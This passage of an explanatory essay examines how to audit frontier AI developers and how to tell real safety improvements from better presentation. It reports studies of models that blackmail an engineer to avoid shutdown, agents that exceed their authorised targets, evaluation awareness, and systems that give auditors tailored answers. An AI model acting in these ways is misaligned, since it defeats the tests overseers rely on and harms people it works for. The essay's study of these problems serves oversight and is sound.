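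Even a thorough auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines a well-protected public product and misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's biological filters seem to be a real case, since they were running on its public products during the eleven months when they were off for contractors. Brundage and colleagues also describe "configuration drift", in which an audit's conclusion no longer holds because the developer has since loosened a filter or given a model a new tool. They want each audit to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

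Current rules specify much less about access, and the accord doesn't specify any. SB 315 sets access requirements for its audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but developers and auditors have yet to put them into practice. The EU code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. The code also doesn't define "appropriate" access, as Charnock and colleagues noted.

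Most outside evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, though inspectors routinely work on site in nuclear power, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. Some AI companies have begun to allow such access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12.

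Embedded evaluators risk capture, which means coming to serve the organisation they examine. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months learn which questions to ask, but they may also adopt the staff's assumptions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. METR can now publish without Anthropic's approval, but its access still depends on Anthropic's permission.

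Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave too few people who understand the models, since many experts hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, other team members should disclose theirs, and recent employees could work on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. This compromise seems sensible for shareholdings, which a register can list. It does less about friendships or an evaluator's hope of working for the company later, so Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period between jobs.

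### Whether the company must respond

A duty to publish an audit changes practice only if some reader can impose consequences for a bad result. Few readers could do so under New York's hiring law, and some employers paid for audits and then kept them off their websites. SB 315 is stronger because it makes the audit compulsory, so a developer can't lawfully avoid a bad result by skipping the audit, although it could still look for a lenient auditor.

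According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 also requires developers to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a safety framework, and the auditor checks compliance. An auditor who took "implement" seriously would have to look at what the company does as well as what it wrote. A serious breach could then lead to penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that these include a specific provision for subsequent violations.

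An audit that checks a developer against its own safety framework can show that the developer broke its commitments, but not that those commitments were too weak. Such audits should therefore make it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks. Their design gives no reason to expect better frameworks unless buyers, insurers or legislators demand them.

The accord has a similar limit. It asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but the company decides how the controls are meant to operate. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for adopting minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor could sign a contract without knowing the standards.

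A narrow audit can still be very useful when a company's worst problem is a failure to carry out its own plan. Anthropic intended its missing filters to run, so whether they were "operating as intended" would have been the right question to ask.

The accord also lets a company use an "auditor or evaluator", so it might keep its pledge with a set of measurements and no judgement.

Of the American measures, the accord deals most directly with repairs, since its signatories agreed to ensure that the problems auditors find are fixed. It is also the only one that nobody can enforce. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, and a regulator can enforce that requirement.

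Pledges may still lead to action. Seven weeks after signing the accord, OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of carrying it out. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed, in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, so competition between the two companies may explain the agreements better than the accord does.

### Who checks the response

Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board makes sure that repairs happen. Unlike an outside evaluator, directors have the authority to order changes. But they answer to the company, and the accord doesn't require the outside auditor to return and test the repair. Desai describes a commercial scheme that does include retesting, a joint product from the accountants' body AICPA and the firm AIUC that certifies AI agents and tests them again every quarter. Both organisations have a commercial interest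 in it, but regular retesting is a good idea even so.

In the Belfer Center study, Casper and colleagues compared the accountability of AI evaluators with that of established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remedy, verification and follow-up, and that these could make companies respond more consistently. Casper also co-wrote the assurance-level proposal, so the two works aren't fully independent evidence.

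The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. When the Department of Transportation receives one, though, it must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests published responses, and a similar rule for AI would make them mandatory.

Such a rule might achieve less in AI than it does in transport. The safety board is backed by an aviation regulator that can ground an aircraft, and a drug regulator can similarly keep a medicine off the market. Under the measures in the table, no American regulator has comparable authority over a frontier model, so developers might answer every finding carefully and on time but change very little.

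Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. California's register is a small step towards such oversight. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. A register could keep out incompetent auditors if the state removes those who do bad work, but it will do little if auditors only have to file a form to stay on it.

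Governments could evaluate AI systems themselves, but their examiners also face pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office. President Trump has also told AI companies to police themselves, and some of their leaders are major political donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Moving an evaluation from a private body to a public one therefore wouldn't automatically make it independent, although none of this shows that anyone has interfered with a test.

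Public checking reduces the need to trust any single examiner, but it conflicts with companies' need for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. This protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses. But the public then has to rely on people who have seen the evidence, as readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic already do.

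The accounting board has a partial solution, which is to keep its inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publish them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. The same rule could give an AI developer time to repair a safeguard before the weakness became public. After the deadline, the regulator could publish the nature and severity of any remaining weakness without describing how to exploit it. A year would probably be too long for AI, since a developer may have replaced the model by then.

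## How to tell changed practice from better presentation

Requiring a company to repair a safeguard by a deadline works only if someone can tell a real repair from a better description of the old safeguard. Investigators have several ways to tell, and each can mislead, but mostly for different reasons, so a change that shows up under several of them is much more believable.

### Baselines and comparisons

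If a company reports that its model now fails 5% of safety tests, the figure means little without an earlier one. A company that picks the starting point after seeing the results can choose a flattering one. An auditor can prevent this by measuring before the company knows about the audit, and by recording in advance the tests, the model version, the scoring rules and how large an improvement would count. These records make it obvious if the company later switches to an easier test or drops a measure that got worse.

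Even a fixed baseline can mislead. If a regulator audits a company because of one unusually bad result, the next result will probably be better whatever the company does, because part of the bad result was chance. Like audit standards, baselines go out of date.

Comparing the audited company with unaudited ones removes some of these problems. If the whole industry is improving, unaudited companies will improve too, and only the extra improvement at audited companies could be an effect of the audit. A regulator may not want to leave any AI company permanently unaudited, but it could audit them in random order and compare the early ones with those still waiting. However, if the waiting companies start fixing problems because they know they will be audited, the comparison will understate the audits' effect. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusual company could distort the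 result.

### Tests the company cannot prepare for

An auditor can keep the date of a test, its content, or both secret. If a company knows the date, it can take extra care that day, as seems to have happened with air pollution on monitored days. If it knows the content, it can prepare for that test alone, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

Unannounced tests work best when they look like ordinary use, because a company can't treat an auditor's requests differently if it can't identify them. Bandy describes "sock puppet" audits, where researchers write programs that impersonate users, and crowdsourced audits, where they hire real users to try the product. But these tests cover only what customers can access, so they can't show how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

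Held-out tests become less reliable with use. An auditor who runs one on the company's own servers leaves the questions in the company's logs, and staff may later train a model on something similar without realising it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on behaviour they meant to hold out, for example by training a model on traps that superficially resemble the ones in their tests. Held-out alignment tests, which METR recommended to Anthropic, therefore need a steady supply of new questions, and somebody has to check that the new ones are as hard as the old.

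After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Interpreting that fall requires knowing whether both models faced the same conditions and whether Astra's training included anything like the test.

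Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. For example, zero failures in 100 independent runs would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%.

### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers. An auditor tests a company's model, the company makes changes, and the auditor tests it again. The two tests are equally difficult, but one is announced and the other is held out. The auditor also gives the held-out test to a similar company that nobody has audited.

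| Company and test | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company, announced test | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Audited company, held-out test | 22% | 19% | 3 points |
| Unaudited company, held-out test | 22% | 20% | 2 points |

The company could truthfully advertise that it had cut failures by three quarters. But only 3 of the 15 points carried over to questions it had not seen. The unaudited company improved by 2 points over the same period, so the improvement left for the audit to explain is

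(22 − 19) − (22 − 20) = 1 point

This calculation assumes that, without the audit, both companies' failure rates would have followed the same trend, which nobody can observe directly. The audit achieved nothing if the audited company had already planned a repair worth 3 points, but it achieved all 3 if the company's failure rate would otherwise have stayed at 22%. The auditor can make the assumption more plausible by showing that the two companies' failure rates moved together for some time before the audit.

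Chance is a further problem. Suppose each of the four held-out measurements uses 1,000 independent cases. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√[(0.22 × 0.78 + 0.19 × 0.81 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.026

The standard error is about 2.6 points, so the estimated effect of 1 point has a 95% range of roughly −4 to +6. The audit might have helped a good deal or made things worse. Cutting the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 26,000 cases per measurement, and the range would still run from about zero to 2 points.

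A thousand cases are enough, though, for the auditor to say with confidence that most of the advertised improvement didn't carry over to the held-out test, even if they can't show whether the audit did any good. The announced test improved by 12 points more than the held-out one, and the standard error of that difference is only about 2.3 points.

The cases also have to be independent. A thousand small variations on ten scenarios contain much less information than a thousand separate scenarios. Adding cases reduces only the sampling error, so it can't make up for having a single comparison company that may differ from the audited one.

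Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a similar pattern in real models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tried to stop a model from taking unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas cut its failure rate on the test from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a held-out audit.

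The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Preparing for a test doesn't always have this result. The researchers also trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. These examples looked quite different from the test, but the model did equally well on it with far less training data, and it also improved on the broader audit. A company that can show improvement on both kinds of test has a much better case that its practice has changed.

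### Checking the auditor

Back-checks like those in Gujarat can catch an auditor who invents results or skips the work, but not a mistake that the auditor and the second team share. If both use the same bad test, or rely on the same figures from the company, they will reach the same wrong result.

AI audits need a back-check of the grading as well, because auditors often use one model to grade another's answers. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model as the judge. When they repeated the grading with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking didn't depend much on which of the two judges they used. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check could miss a bias towards OpenAI's models that both judges shared. Sheahan and Carroll, who published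 the work on OpenAI's blog, acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### Comparing logs with policy

An auditor can compare practice with policy by checking written promises against records. If a company promises to filter every conversation, the auditor can draw a random sample of conversations from every route into the model and count how many went through the filter. This kind of check could have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters.

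Logs can also reveal unintended departures from policy. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning its models write before they answer. It disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a technical error had let the reward depend on that reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly towards the end of training. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but Redwood Research argues that repeated accidents of this type show that the company's processes are inadequate. A policy document alone would not have revealed these accidents.

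A log records only what its designers chose to record. It may show that a filter ran but not whether the filter could recognise a dangerous request. An auditor who receives an extract prepared by the company can't be sure it is complete. A company can also make its practice match its policy by weakening the policy, so the auditor should compare the logs with the old policy too.

### Costly decisions

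Expensive decisions, such as postponing the release of a profitable model, withdrawing a product, or moving engineers or computing power from new features to safety work, are fairly good evidence that a finding mattered inside the company. A company that wants only to look careful has little reason to give up that money when it could publish a promise for much less. The best evidence is a dated internal record that links the decision to the finding.

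These decisions can also mislead. A company may postpone a model because it lacks chips or because the model isn't good enough, then say it did so for safety. It may also relabel existing staff as safety staff. Even a safety team that really grows can shrink as a share of the company. If a hypothetical company's safety team grows from 40 to 60 people while its total staff grows from 1,000 to 2,000, the team's share falls from 4% to 3%. Auditors should ask for shares as well as totals, and use the same definition of safety work before and after.

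Spending also doesn't show that anything became safer, because a large team can work hard on a safeguard that fails. Costly decisions reveal a company's priorities, but testing is still needed to show whether the work succeeded.

### Incident records and staff reports

Incident counts come closer to measuring the harm that audits should prevent, but they can mislead because they also depend on what share of incidents the company notices. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and notices 20% of them, then after an audit has 60 and notices half. Its recorded incidents would rise from 20 to 30, although actual incidents fell by 40%. Recorded injuries at American factories rose for a similar reason after fines for poor record-keeping.

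An auditor can measure detection separately by planting harmless fake incidents and counting how many the company catches. Recording who discovered each real incident, and how long it took, also helps. If the total rises while the company finds a larger share of incidents itself, and sooner, detection has probably improved. If customers and journalists keep finding serious incidents that the company missed, a low total in its own records is not good evidence that incidents are rare.

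Users sometimes find faults that formal tests miss. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users noticed that the site's software cropped photographs to show white faces and leave out Black ones. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. Users then tested it together by posting pictures and discussing the results. Their complaints were valuable because users used the product in ways its developers hadn't expected. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of improvement, because it also depends on how much publicity a problem gets.

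Staff can report things that no log contains, such as an instruction to skip a test before a launch. They need protection from retaliation and somewhere outside the company to take the report. If no one reports anything, employees may have nothing to report or may be afraid to speak. In a team of five, even an anonymous report may identify its author. Some reports will be mistaken, so an auditor should use them to decide which records to examine and whom to interview.

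### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. It makes AI harder to audit than a factory, because even if auditors keep the test questions from the company, the model may still recognise the test and behave unusually well.

Outside testers have faced this problem since at least 2025. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason. Early in 2026, Apollo saw so much of this awareness in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that it gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. That decision was useful because a reassuring paragraph in the system card, though easy to write, would have been hard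 to interpret.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 over three working days. Its results, which appear in the same system card, show why it isn't enough to count how often a model mentions a test:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

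The newest model was the best at recognising tests but the least likely to mention them, so someone who read only the first row would wrongly conclude that awareness had fallen sharply.

Other models can recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to need the answer. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest scored highest.

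The scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices on its own, and a model could also answer dishonestly. A different mixture of real conversations could change the ranking, because all six judges in one experiment rated conversations with Claude models as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models.

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal signals. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six open-weight models they studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signals did little to predict which answers would contain one.

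Training a model not to mention tests could therefore make matters worse. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams taught models the harmless habit of adding a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use. The researchers then removed every detected remark about testing from the main model's reasoning. The model still added the notes more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points.

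### What recognition does to the results

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals behind Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. It reports that when some of those signals were suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

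In a similar experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly helping with misuse, and little effect on its other measures. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

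*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that awareness of being tested can make a model comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences. A test may therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide one.

An invented example shows how awareness can imitate a repair. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 20% of the test cases, its measured failure rate is

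0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

If the next version of the model recognises 60% of the tests and is otherwise identical, the measured failure rate falls to 11%, but the rate in real use is still 20%. A baseline, a held-out test and an honest back-check would all confirm the apparent improvement. Comparison with an unaudited company would help only if that company's model had become equally good at recognising tests.

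### How evaluators adjust

Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable a test is and publishing that figure beside the safety result. Readers can then judge how much to trust the result, though the figure doesn't correct it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can go further by suppressing the internal signs that the model recognises the test and then repeating it, as Anthropic did. Few outside evaluators have that access.

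Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes research on the inner workings of models, describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. The tool detected less awareness of being tested when researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic. The researchers can't confirm the measurements directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes.

The most promising adjustment is to replace artificial tests with real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company removes the last answer from a recent conversation, has an unreleased model write a new one, and counts the failures. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests.

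OpenAI also made it possible to disprove the method. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions of how often the model would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then compared them with what happened. Across several models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. Recording predictions before a release is much better than announcing afterwards that the tests had been accurate.

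The method can't find very rare failures, which OpenAI puts at fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure might well be that rare, so evaluators still need tests that try to provoke one. People may also use a more capable model differently from how they used the older one in the recorded conversations.

Outsiders usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of these chats, they predicted the real failure rates of recent OpenAI models to within roughly a factor of three on average. That is accurate enough to notice a tenfold increase, but far too rough to detect the 1-point effect in the worked comparison.

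Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely tied to agents than for the others. Public collections of long agent sessions might reduce these errors. Outsiders would still need the company's help to learn how accurate their predictions were, because only the company knows the true rates.

### Audits that allow for tailored answers

A company can also deliberately give an auditor different answers from those it gives its users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how an auditor might detect this. The paper points out that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify a platform in advance, which gives the platform time to prepare.

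An auditor might check whether software that makes yes-or-no decisions approves two groups at the same rate. This check is easy to pass dishonestly because it ignores whether the decisions are correct. A lender that approves 50% of men and 30% of women could pass by approving more women during the audit and then returning to its usual decisions.

The proposed defence is to collect a private set of cases for which the auditor already knows the right answers. The auditor then checks whether the decisions are equal and whether they are about as accurate as an honest system's. To pass the equality check, the lender has to change some of its decisions. If the changes introduce enough errors, it fails the accuracy check.

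The auditor has to keep the private set secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. If the audit is worth doing, at least one set of answers must pass both checks, and a platform that knows both checks can give those answers. A secret standard is awkward for a regulator that wants to be open about its rules, but the regulator can still publish what it measures and how it decides, and keep only the individual cases secret.

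The auditor also has to decide how many errors to tolerate. Tolerating too few would mean accusing honest companies whose software makes ordinary mistakes, but the more errors the auditor tolerates, the more unfairness a dishonest company can hide.

Even a well-chosen limit will miss some manipulation. Suppose the lender normally refuses qualified women and approves them only during the audit. Its answers to the auditor would be more accurate than its usual decisions, so the accuracy check would not reveal the problem. To catch this, the auditor would also need to see ordinary decisions, for example by submitting applications that look like any other customer's and comparing the results with those of the official audit.

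These methods are still far from a practical audit of frontier AI. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) called it an open question whether practical methods were possible, and noted that researchers had demonstrated one earlier approach only with simple models on small datasets. The 2025 experiments used larger collections of tables and images but still dealt with yes-or-no decisions. Many questions about an AI agent's conduct have no single right answer to compare with.

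The basic precautions still apply. Auditors can keep their comparison cases private, make some tests look like ordinary use, and compare answers given during an audit with those given outside it. These steps help against evaluation awareness as well as deliberate deception.

### Questions to ask about a claimed improvement

| Question | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|
| Did somebody fix the test, the model version and the scoring in advance? | The company changed one of them, or chose the starting point, after seeing results |
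| Does the improvement appear on a test the company hasn't seen? | Failures fall on the announced test but hardly at all on the held-out one |
| Did similar organisations improve without an audit? | They improved by about as much over the same period |
| Is the change larger than chance would explain? | The range of plausible effects includes zero |
| Has an independent team repeated the measurement? | The team gets a worse result, or had to use figures supplied by the company |
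| Do the logs show the new safeguard working everywhere it should? | Some routes bypass it, or the company narrowed its policy to match the logs |
| Did the company give up time, money or staff to make the change? | It has no dated record of such a decision, or it only relabelled existing work |
| Are there fewer serious incidents, allowing for better detection? | The company misses planted incidents, or outsiders keep finding real ones first |
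| Does the model behave equally well when it can't recognise a test? | Failures rise in replayed conversations or when researchers suppress its awareness |
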